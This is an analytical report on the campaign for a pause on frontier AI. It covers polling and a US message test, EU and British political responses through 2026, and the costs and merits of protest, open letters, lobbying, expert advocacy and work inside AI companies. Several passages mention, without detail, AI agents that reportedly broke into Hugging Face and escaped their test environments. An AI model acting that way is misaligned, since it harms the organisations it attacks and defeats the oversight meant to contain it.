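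Pollsters have more often asked people in the EU what worries them about AI than whether they want a pause. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in France, Germany, Poland, Britain and the United States. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. About 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But when asked to name important problems, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone with these views might tell a pollster that AI should slow down and still choose a party for other reasons.

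Many Europeans also see benefits in AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 summary of Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, in which over 60% viewed AI and robots at work positively, although 84% said workplace AI needed careful management.

In various polls up to late 2025, the share of people who said they were concerned about losing control of AI held steady at about 60%. If protests had been changing many minds, that share should have risen. But crowds of a few hundred are too small for a national poll to detect their effect, and nobody has compared places with and without AI protests as the Tea Party study compared rainy and dry counties.

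Campaigners can at least find out which arguments work. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to test which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

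People who rate messages one at a time can call all of them important, whereas this method forces them to choose. Suppose that a message appears 100 times, and that people pick it as the best of the four 40 times and as the worst 15 times. A simple score would be:

(40 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.25

A message that people chose as best and worst equally often would score zero.

| Theme | How it did | Who or what made a difference |
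|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Messages that described a risk did especially well |
| Children | High | The three messages did about equally well; women responded more than men |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Strongest among those aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | One message, about an AI therapist, pulled the average down |
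| Existential risk | Lowest | Worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24 |

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. Nuclear war is a counterexample, since fear of it brought millions onto the streets in the early 1980s. They answer that many people then could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but the message test did not measure any of these causes.

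The ranking is also relative, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. Nobody checked whether the respondents later signed or wrote anything. The test took place in one country, nine months before the Hugging Face attack gave people a real incident to think about.

The winning messages may not help protesters who want a pause, because people could respond by demanding measures that don't require a halt to training frontier models. A parent who worries about chatbots may want age limits, and a worker may want protection from dismissal. The focus groups also suggested that many workers do not connect the risk to their jobs with politics at all, because they think it is up to them to retrain.

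PauseAI UK hopes that concern about jobs or autonomous weapons will lead people to concern about extinction. It regards its name as a safeguard, because a group called PauseAI cannot easily drop the demand for a pause. The 2023 study of GM crops advised campaigners to talk less about extinction and more about injustice. The message test supports talking less about extinction more than it supports talking about injustice, because the messages about inequality also did poorly.

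### Brussels after the rally

The EU is a good test of the protests' effect because campaigners at the February rally asked it for a specific action, opening negotiations on a pause treaty. The table shows what EU politicians did over the next nine months.

| Date | What happened | Why it was not a negotiating mandate for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2026 | A draft resolution in the European Parliament called for a global AI treaty | It was only a draft, and it set no limit on training |
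| 16 September | Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown and offered to meet AI companies | She did not ask the Council to authorise treaty talks |
| 22 October | Several MEPs called for a treaty or international inspections | They were giving their own views in a debate |
| 12 November | Parliament called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation | The resolution is not binding and does not ask for a pause |

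Von der Leyen had the most power to advance the campaign's demand. As head of the Commission, she could have proposed that it recommend treaty negotiations. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes her annual speech to the Parliament as support for a pause, but the words it quotes are about slowing down. She said she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts, but companies that slow down voluntarily can speed up again.

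She did promise to work with countries such as Canada and Britain on testing and verification, both of which a pause treaty would need. In the same speech, she proposed banning children under 13 from social media, while for frontier AI she offered a discussion. That difference fits the results of the message test rather well.

Some MEPs went further in the October debate. According to Soares, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules that would include both the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections like the IAEA's and mandatory tests before AI systems go on the market. Like PauseAI's licensing system, his plan would cover releases, but it would not require approval before training.

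Other speakers wanted less. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, suggested a global forum. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the rules.

The Brussels Times reported that MEPs passed the November resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. They wanted an international agreement on technologies that affect global security and society, with the EU taking a leading role. But as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* noted, the resolution is not binding, so neither the Commission nor the Council has to act on it.

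Nuclear non-proliferation is also an odd model for a pause. The 1968 treaty commits five countries to negotiate disarmament but lets them keep their nuclear weapons, and it bars its other members from acquiring any. It also encourages civilian use of nuclear technology. A similar agreement on AI could leave frontier development to the United States and China and still satisfy the resolution. MEPs also said in the resolution that safeguards should not hold back innovation and that Europe should "scale up" its own technology.

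By the end of 2026 the Commission had not recommended treaty negotiations. It normally answers the Parliament's resolutions in writing within three months, so it should reply to this one by mid-February 2027.

### Did the rally bring this about?

The Parliament's call for a treaty predates the November vote. In a draft of 25 March for the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis had already asked governments to negotiate a global treaty or convention on AI in good time, comparing AI with mid-twentieth-century nuclear technology. The incidents of July 2026 and the September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came later and could not have prompted that request.

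The rally took place 30 days before the date on the draft, so it could have influenced it. But the file number shows that the Parliament had already opened the subject in 2025. Kefalogiannis, a Greek MEP, belongs to the same centre-right group as Ondřej Kolář, who hosted PauseAI's conference, and he may have heard about it. If so, little of what the speakers said reached his draft. Most of the draft concerns elections and the Parliament's own powers. The dangers it names include false answers from AI systems and job losses, but it does not mention superintelligence, a pause or the protesters.

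Others besides him were considering a treaty that spring. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) announced a meeting on 14 April where members of national parliaments would discuss a "possible International Convention" on AI and he would present his draft.

The request became more specific between March and November. The March draft mentioned nuclear technology only as a comparison, and its paragraph on the treaty gave the EU no special role. By November, MEPs wanted a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU taking the lead. The summer's events could explain the change, because they had made AI look more like a security problem.

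Von der Leyen's speech is easier to trace, because she used Amodei's phrase and relied on the authority of executives. The week before, Amodei had published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. Von der Leyen told MEPs that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted "to pace the frontier", and argued that politicians should be as clear about this as the developers were.

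Von der Leyen also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, politicians who worried about losing control of AI could cite a real event as well as predictions. Lagodinsky made the same argument in October, when he replied to Kokalari by citing agents that had escaped their test environments. The incidents may have influenced von der Leyen both directly and by encouraging executives to speak out. She gives this speech every September, so its date does not help separate these two influences.

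Warnings from employees probably mattered less to the timing. In the October debate Alexandra Geese, a German Green, cited a June 2024 letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the financial incentives that lead AI companies to avoid oversight. She used it to argue against relying on the companies, saying that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". But the letter was more than two years old when von der Leyen backed a slowdown. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was much more recent, and Reuters mentions it as one reason for the growing alarm, but does not report that von der Leyen cited it.

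Neither Reuters nor Soares reports that any politician mentioned the protesters. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because a politician who wants to sound responsible has more to gain from quoting chief executives than from quoting protesters. A slightly better test is whether the MEPs who asked for a treaty in October attended PauseAI's conference. None of those Soares names was among the four MEPs PauseAI quoted from the conference, but four others attended, and some of October's speakers may have been among them.

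Protests could also have influenced von der Leyen indirectly, through the executives she quoted. Amodei called for a slowdown a year after Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic and after several marches aimed at the heads of AI companies. But he had ignored the hunger strike, and the incidents of 2026 gave him a much stronger reason to change his position.

### Meanwhile, the law became looser

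EU politicians became more worried about AI in 2026, but they gave companies more time to comply with the AI Act. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, less than four months after the rally, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that helps employers choose staff, were due to apply from August 2026, but companies now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the deadline moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. MEPs had proposed both dates, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* (2026).

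Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reported that the liberals and two far-right groups in the Parliament thought the changes too modest. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed a new ban on apps that create fake nude images of people.

The delay affects rules on how businesses use AI and leaves in place the separate duties for developers of frontier models, so it was not a direct defeat for the pause campaign. But the protesters got a resolution rather than the treaty they had asked for, while companies seeking simpler rules got a change in the law.

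The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people to claim compensation when AI harms them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but that was a year before the Brussels rally, so it isn't evidence that the rally failed. The Commission's refusal to revive the directive in 2026, after public alarm had grown, is stronger evidence that the protests have had little effect. Brando Benifei, who had spoken at PauseAI's conference, argued that fines under the AI Act can punish companies without compensating anyone.

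Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who answered MEPs in October, said that the Commission had supported the directive to make it easier to sue AI companies but met "big reluctance" from national governments in the Council. The same governments would have to authorise negotiations on a pause treaty. Since they resisted the directive, they are unlikely to agree to stop AI companies from training new models.

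Outside the EU, politicians have put forward bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain, but neither country has passed one.

### The campaign over Google DeepMind

In Britain, PauseAI made a smaller request of a single company, Google DeepMind, and the link between protest and result is easier to follow. The campaign began in June 2025 with a protest over the safety promises the company had made in Seoul. The protesters demanded, among other things, that it name the outside testers of each model.

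In August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 63 British politicians. TIME, which broke the story, established that Google DeepMind had not given the British government's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that prompted the protest.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. This time it gave the institute early access and said so in its announcement, where it also named three outside companies that had assessed the model. This met part of what the protesters had asked for in June, but not their demand for a timetable for future reports.

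The timing suggests that the campaign may have had an effect. A company that wants good relations with the British government has reason to care when 63 politicians accuse it of breaking a promise, and giving the institute early access was a small concession. PauseAI UK notes that the change followed the letter but does not claim that the letter caused it, and Google has not credited the campaign.

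Google might have brought in outside testers even without the letter, because of EU law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Google had announced in July, before the letter appeared, that it would sign the accompanying code of practice. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should arrange independent testing. The code does not require them to use a British institute, but this one is among the most experienced testers of frontier models and an obvious choice. The letter may still have made Google act sooner or more publicly.

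If the campaign made a difference, the letter probably contributed more than the protest. The June crowd was small, whereas the letter put elected politicians on record and gave TIME a story. The protest may still have helped by making the complaint public and giving volunteers a first success to build on.

PauseAI UK also used its new contacts to propose and help organise a debate on AI safety in the British Parliament in December 2025. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. The debate could not change the law because it took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without deciding on legislation.

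Since then the group has asked the government for measures that don't require a treaty. One is an amendment to a cyber security bill, so that the AI Security Institute would hear about attacks that use AI in new ways. Another is a British law on liability for harm from AI, which PauseAI UK considers the most useful measure the country could realistically pass soon. Like early access to Gemini 3 Pro, these measures would leave companies free to train their next model.

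## How does protest compare with other ways of seeking a pause?

PauseAI UK's campaign over Google DeepMind used a protest and a letter signed by politicians, and the letter probably had more effect. Instead of marching, people who want a pause could publish open letters, lobby legislators, advise the officials who draft laws or take jobs in AI companies. EU citizens can also organise a formal petition that the Commission has to answer. None of these methods has brought about a pause, but lobbying has made more progress in the British Parliament than marching, and expert advice helped to produce binding EU rules for frontier models.

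### Open letters

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

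The companies carried on, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected that the letter focused on science fiction instead of the harm AI was already doing. The letter may still have made governments act sooner. Britain hosted the first AI summit that November, although ChatGPT had already made ministers pay attention to AI.

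The October 2025 statement was stricter. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both scientific agreement and strong public support for building it. Its signatories ranged from Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, so opponents could not easily dismiss the demand as partisan. But signing takes a minute, and legislators can't tell from a list of famous names whether any voters care.

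Letters also reach fewer politicians than one might expect. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, has met lawmakers more than 300 times. Most of these lawmakers had never heard of the statement, according to the group's appeal to large donors, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). ControlAI still finds the statement very useful because its staff can show it to politicians who doubt that serious people fear extinction from AI.

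### Lobbying legislators

ControlAI began to approach British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff briefed any who would meet them and asked each to sign a public statement. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that about three full-time staff had gathered 125 signatures by May 2026, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed after the meeting.

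The signatories called superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asked Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They did not ask for a pause, so a politician could sign the statement and be satisfied with mandatory testing.

In their review, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank it at or near the top for speed. They disclose that they belong to a group founded by ControlAI staff, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. The ranking also depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. ControlAI recruited about three MPs a month, whereas the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the EU, recruited about seven. But the People's Pledge began with the support of 61% of the public and signed up Boris Johnson within ten days,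 while few MPs had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started.

One point in favour of outside pressure is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005 and persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Three and a half years after it began, Britain had the world's first binding national climate law. The campaign shows that legislators may pass a specific law when many voters contact them about it. However, the campaign had at least 120 staff, so its success doesn't show that a small group should copy it.

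By September 2026 some parliamentarians were willing to support a ban. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around human authorities. It would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build such a system. This definition of superintelligence avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but regulators would have to predict what a system could do before anyone had built it.

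Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

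Bills of this kind seldom become law. Sobel introduced his under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The next debate on it was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, and that MPs often use such bills to raise awareness. In that respect, the bill has much the same purpose as a march.

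AI companies have far better access to ministers than campaigners do. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meetings do not prove influence, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. That choice may help explain why it persuaded so many MPs but not the government.

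The signatories' request about the G20 did better. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the guardrails he wanted, including human control of AI systems and independent checks on developers, but does not mention a halt to training. Burnham relied on a warning from the government's own AI Security Institute and had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the letter was probably a minor influence at most.

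In November a Commons committee came closer to what PauseAI wants by calling for a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Such a regulator could stop a dangerous training run in Britain, but companies could carry on training elsewhere. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, was due to lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls it the first of its kind, though PauseAI UK had helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall a year earlier.

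ControlAI is now trying the same method abroad. It had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 of them in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI followed. ControlAI says that with $50m a year it could match its British work in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. It has already started in Germany, whose vote would count heavily if the Council of the EU considered a negotiating mandate.

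ControlAI estimates that a budget of $50m a year would give it about a 10% chance of winning an international ban, and that $500m would raise the chance to about 30%. These figures are guesses about something that has never happened. One reader thought they were far too high and asked whether ControlAI had any record of accurate forecasts to justify them.

### Expert advocacy in EU lawmaking

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Under that approach, a hospital that used a model might have had more duties than the company that trained it. The Future of Life Institute and other groups argued that developers should be responsible too. This became much easier to argue after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because MEPs could then try a general-purpose system themselves.

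The rules were nearly dropped at the last stage, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the developers of these models. They preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral AI in Paris. Negotiators kept the duties in the deal they reached that December. Transformer credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with promoting the Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

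The Commission then appointed independent specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which helped to define what the duties meant in practice. Around 1,000 people, including company representatives, took part in the consultation. The drafting involved decisions that a street protest could not have made, such as what a developer should test for and what it should report after an accident.

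This is the strongest case for inside work in Brussels, because the duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them. But the law does not let the Commission stop training, and the experts had an existing bill to improve. Nobody has proposed an EU pause treaty, so they have no official draft to amend. They could write one, but politicians would still need a reason to take it up.

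### Work inside AI companies

Safety researchers at the leading companies have persuaded their employers to set aside significant computing power for alignment research, Transformer reports. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

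Employees of AI companies can ask for more testing or a later release, and they often understand the danger better than outsiders do. But they are unlikely to win a long pause while rival companies carry on. Critics also accuse companies of "safetywashing", or employing safety researchers to look responsible while building more powerful systems as fast as before.

Insiders may be most useful to the pause campaign when they speak in public. They helped to build the technology, so politicians cannot dismiss them as ill-informed as easily as they can marchers. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for the company,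 said that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Former employees also spoke to the Commons committee about commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

### The European Citizens' Initiative

The European Citizens' Initiative lets EU citizens ask the Commission to propose a law. The organisers must include people living in at least seven member states. They then have 12 months to collect a million signatures across the EU, and must reach a minimum number in at least seven countries. The minimum is the country's number of MEPs multiplied by 720, the size of the European Parliament. Belgium has 22 MEPs, so its minimum is:

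22 × 720 = 15,840 signatures

Germany's minimum is 69,120 signatures. Once national authorities have checked the signatures, the Commission must meet the organisers, and the European Parliament holds a public hearing. Within six months the Commission must explain what it will do and why, but it doesn't have to propose anything. In 2021, after 1.4 million people had signed an initiative against caged farming, the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 but missed the deadline.

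There appears to be no registered initiative for a pause on frontier AI. The closest precedent is a campaign to ban mass surveillance by facial recognition and similar technology, which began in 2021 and fell far short of a million signatures. A campaign to stop publishers from disabling video games that people had bought passed a million in 2025, so a technical subject need not be an obstacle, though the gamers were angry about something that had already happened to them.

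The Commission can refuse to register an initiative that clearly falls outside its powers, but it would probably have to register a request for treaty negotiations. In 2017 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had been wrong to reject an initiative against trade agreements with the United States and Canada, so citizens can use the procedure to influence treaty talks. Campaigners for a pause could ask the Commission to recommend a negotiating mandate, the first step the Brussels protesters need.

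A European Citizens' Initiative with a million signatures would oblige the Commission to reply to the protesters' demand, which no rally can do, and would show how many people in each country supported it. But if organisers registered one in early 2027 and used all the time available, the reply might not come until late 2028. PauseAI would also need about 10,000 times as many signatures as it had people at its Brussels rally. If it fell far short, governments would have good evidence that few Europeans cared.

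### What do the strategies cost?

| Strategy and example | Cost | People needed | Main audience | Most concrete result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest: PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year, including its lobbying | A small staff, volunteers and hundreds of marchers | Press, public, companies | Possibly early government access to Gemini 3 Pro | A small crowd makes support look weak |
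| Open letter: March 2023 | Mostly the organisers' time | A few organisers and well-known signatories | Press and governments | More political attention to AI | Signatories carry on as before |
| Lobbying: ControlAI in Britain | About three full-time salaries, plus support from colleagues | A few advisers and willing legislators | Backbench MPs and peers | A bill to ban superintelligence | Ministers ignore the legislators |
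| Expert advocacy: the AI Act | Specialists' salaries over several years | A small number of policy and technical experts | Officials, MEPs and national negotiators | Binding duties for developers | Governments weaken or delay the rules |
| Work inside a company: OpenAI's superintelligence team | Paid by the company | Researchers with rare skills | Executives and colleagues | A public promise of computing power | The company drops the promise |

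The figure for PauseAI UK comes from its director, Miller. In *AMA*, Elmore put salaries at PauseAI US at $260,000 a year; events and running costs would bring the total to nearly $300,000. Each group pays for both protests and lobbying from one budget, so these totals do not show what a protest costs.

Cost per result can also mislead. PauseAI UK persuaded 63 politicians to sign its letter to Google DeepMind, or about £1,600 per signature if the letter took its whole budget for a year. But the same budget paid for marches and a parliamentary debate, and complaining about one company's broken promise is much easier than supporting a ban. A signature on PauseAI UK's letter, a signature on ControlAI's statement and a clause in the AI Act are too different to add together.

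A fair ranking would also need to establish what would have happened without each campaign. The Hugging Face attack made politicians more receptive to everyone who warned about AI, so campaigns that were active in September 2026 look more effective than they would have a year earlier. No frontier pause exists, so nobody can check which kind of result leads to one. A group might gather hundreds of signatures cheaply, only for none of them to matter when governments negotiate.

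### The argument over protest among AI safety advocates

In 2023 Holly Elmore, who now directs PauseAI US, argued that the AI safety field was using only half the methods it had. She had previously worked on animal welfare, where negotiators and protesters often help each other. A food company is more likely to sign an agreement on the treatment of hens if it expects bad publicity for refusing. Similarly, she expected AI companies to welcome outside testers once the public was angry enough. She also argued that calling for a pause would make smaller requests, such as licensing, sound moderate.

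The claim that marching for a pause helps groups with more moderate demands has less support than it may seem. In the experiments on radical flanks, extreme tactics helped moderate groups but extreme aims alone did not, so a lawful march may not have this effect. The argument about bad publicity is stronger because it relies on a company's wish to avoid trouble and doesn't require anyone to change their opinion.

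Some politicians may also want to see a crowd before they act. A British PauseAI activist reports that politicians often ask lobbyists why nobody is protesting if the issue is so important, but admits that this might not be their real reason for refusing. The activist names no politician, but the report fits the organisers' account of the Brussels conference, where Saskia Bricmont reportedly agreed with them and asked for more public support.

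Social Change Lab reached a similar conclusion about the whole field in a 2025 report, quoted by Transformer, which described most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It thought social movements could be well suited to AI because the technology is changing quickly and affects so many parts of life. Social Change Lab specialises in studying protest, so it may be inclined to see a use for it. Its description of the field was fair at the time, but ControlAI's mailing list and the marches of 2026 have since made it less accurate.

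Critics worry most about credibility. In an online argument with Elmore, one of them feared that many people would first hear about the danger of AI from protesters who looked like cranks, and then be harder to persuade. Elmore replied that small protests were the only way to get to big ones. Another participant, who had been involved in large protests over internet freedom and a railway project in Germany, remembered no series of small protests beforehand. Others pointed out that Germans had been protesting about the environment for decades, so those large protests did have precursors.

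By the end of the exchange, some participants had reached a middle position, that a small group may be worth keeping even if it never grows by itself, because it can organise people after an accident. Germany had mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, while many other countries had almost none, and one participant credited Germany's existing environmental movement. The Hugging Face attack brought PauseAI many volunteers but no mass protest, so this theory still needs a better test.

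Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, objects to building a mass movement at all. Transformer reports that he expects it to adopt crude slogans and impractical demands, and fears that careful organisations will suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, gave data centres' water use as an example of a subject on which safety campaigners and other opponents of AI cannot agree. Elmore answers that protesters need to explain what they want a law to achieve, while legislators and experts work out the wording.

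At a lobbying workshop in Washington in 2026, Connor Leahy, an AI executive who campaigns against superintelligence, advised PauseAI US volunteers to ask for a "multilateral agreement" rather than a treaty, because a treaty needs ratification by the Senate. One participant thought this was good advice for a policy expert but noted that "treaty" fits on a protest sign. Using "treaty" on signs probably does little harm if somebody else in the campaign can explain how it differs from a multilateral agreement.

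Elmore accepts that public campaigning could make AI a partisan issue. She imagined Trump adopting the phrase "Pause AI" and his opponents then rejecting it overnight. The American demand for a ban now has the opposite problem, since its main sponsors are two politicians on the left and Republicans controlled Congress when they announced their bill. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians all signed the British letter. That suggests private briefings can keep an issue from becoming partisan, although British politics was less divided over AI to begin with.

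Private lobbying also has critics. In a comment on ControlAI's appeal for $50m, one reader argued that warning powerful people about AI had already backfired, because Musk's fear of it led him to help found OpenAI, and that politicians who understood how powerful AI could become might likewise want it for themselves. ControlAI replied that Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, had kept doing their usual jobs when they founded AI companies, whereas a democratic government should be more cautious because it spreads a decision among many people. The reader was not convinced and wanted a public movement strong enough to overrule the people at the top.

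### When the strategies help each other, and when they compete

The strategies often depend on one another. ControlAI's lobbyists rely on a public statement by scientists and executives, and the Commons committee heard from people who had worked in AI companies. Protesters also need experts to translate "pause" into rules about chips and training runs. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade because it changed people's minds quickly and overcame powerful economic interests. Transformer adds that the campaign's leaders worked on Parliament and public opinion at the same time. But the campaign took 20 years to win its first major law, which is longer than most people in PauseAI think they have.

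Many groups already combine protest with lobbying. Elmore says that PauseAI US does both for the same purpose, to show politicians that countries could agree not to build AGI. At its Washington conference, the group arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people and protested outside the Capitol. A participant found the meetings promising but thought few outsiders noticed the protest. PauseAI's international roadmap includes workshops where people write to national politicians to ask for treaty negotiations. These workshops should suit the EU particularly well, since national governments decide whether to authorise its treaty negotiations.

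Emails from voters have so far been a weaker tool than face-to-face meetings. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these produced five to ten signatures on the group's statement, less than one for every 1,000 emails. But volunteers wrote them at almost no cost to ControlAI, and a politician who has heard from constituents may be more willing to accept a meeting.

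The groups compete for people less than one might expect, because organising a rally and doing alignment research take different skills. Elmore, for example, did not work on AI safety before she began campaigning for a pause. Policy specialists are scarcer, because ControlAI, the companies and government institutes all want to hire them. Volunteers also have limited free time. Someone in Brussels with one free afternoon a month could achieve more by visiting their MEP than by joining a rally of 100 people, unless the rally would bring in others who might later visit their own MEPs.

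Money is a more serious constraint. ControlAI and PauseAI UK can both appeal to wealthy donors, but only PauseAI UK can take £50 from a marcher, because ControlAI asks for gifts of at least $100,000 and does not currently accept small donations. Both have far less money than their opponents. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reports that two groups friendly to the AI industry each planned to spend about $100m or more on the 2026 American elections, which is several hundred times PauseAI UK's annual spending.

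The groups also disagree about what to tell the public. ControlAI talks only about extinction, because it thinks people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for weak laws. Many protest organisers welcome anyone who is angry about jobs or data centres. Warnings about existential risk did worst in the American message test, so ControlAI's approach may work better with an MP in a half-hour meeting than with a crowd.

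Inside and outside work conflict most over reputation. A researcher who needs a company's permission to study its models may not want to be seen protesting outside its office. PauseAI US refuses to work with AI companies because it fears they would gain influence over it. Insiders and protesters can still help each other if they keep their roles separate, as the Future of Life Institute did when one of its policy experts spoke at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament. PauseAI UK may be so closely associated with protest that its lobbying gets little credit. A reader of its funding appeal had "no idea" it had been so successful with MPs.
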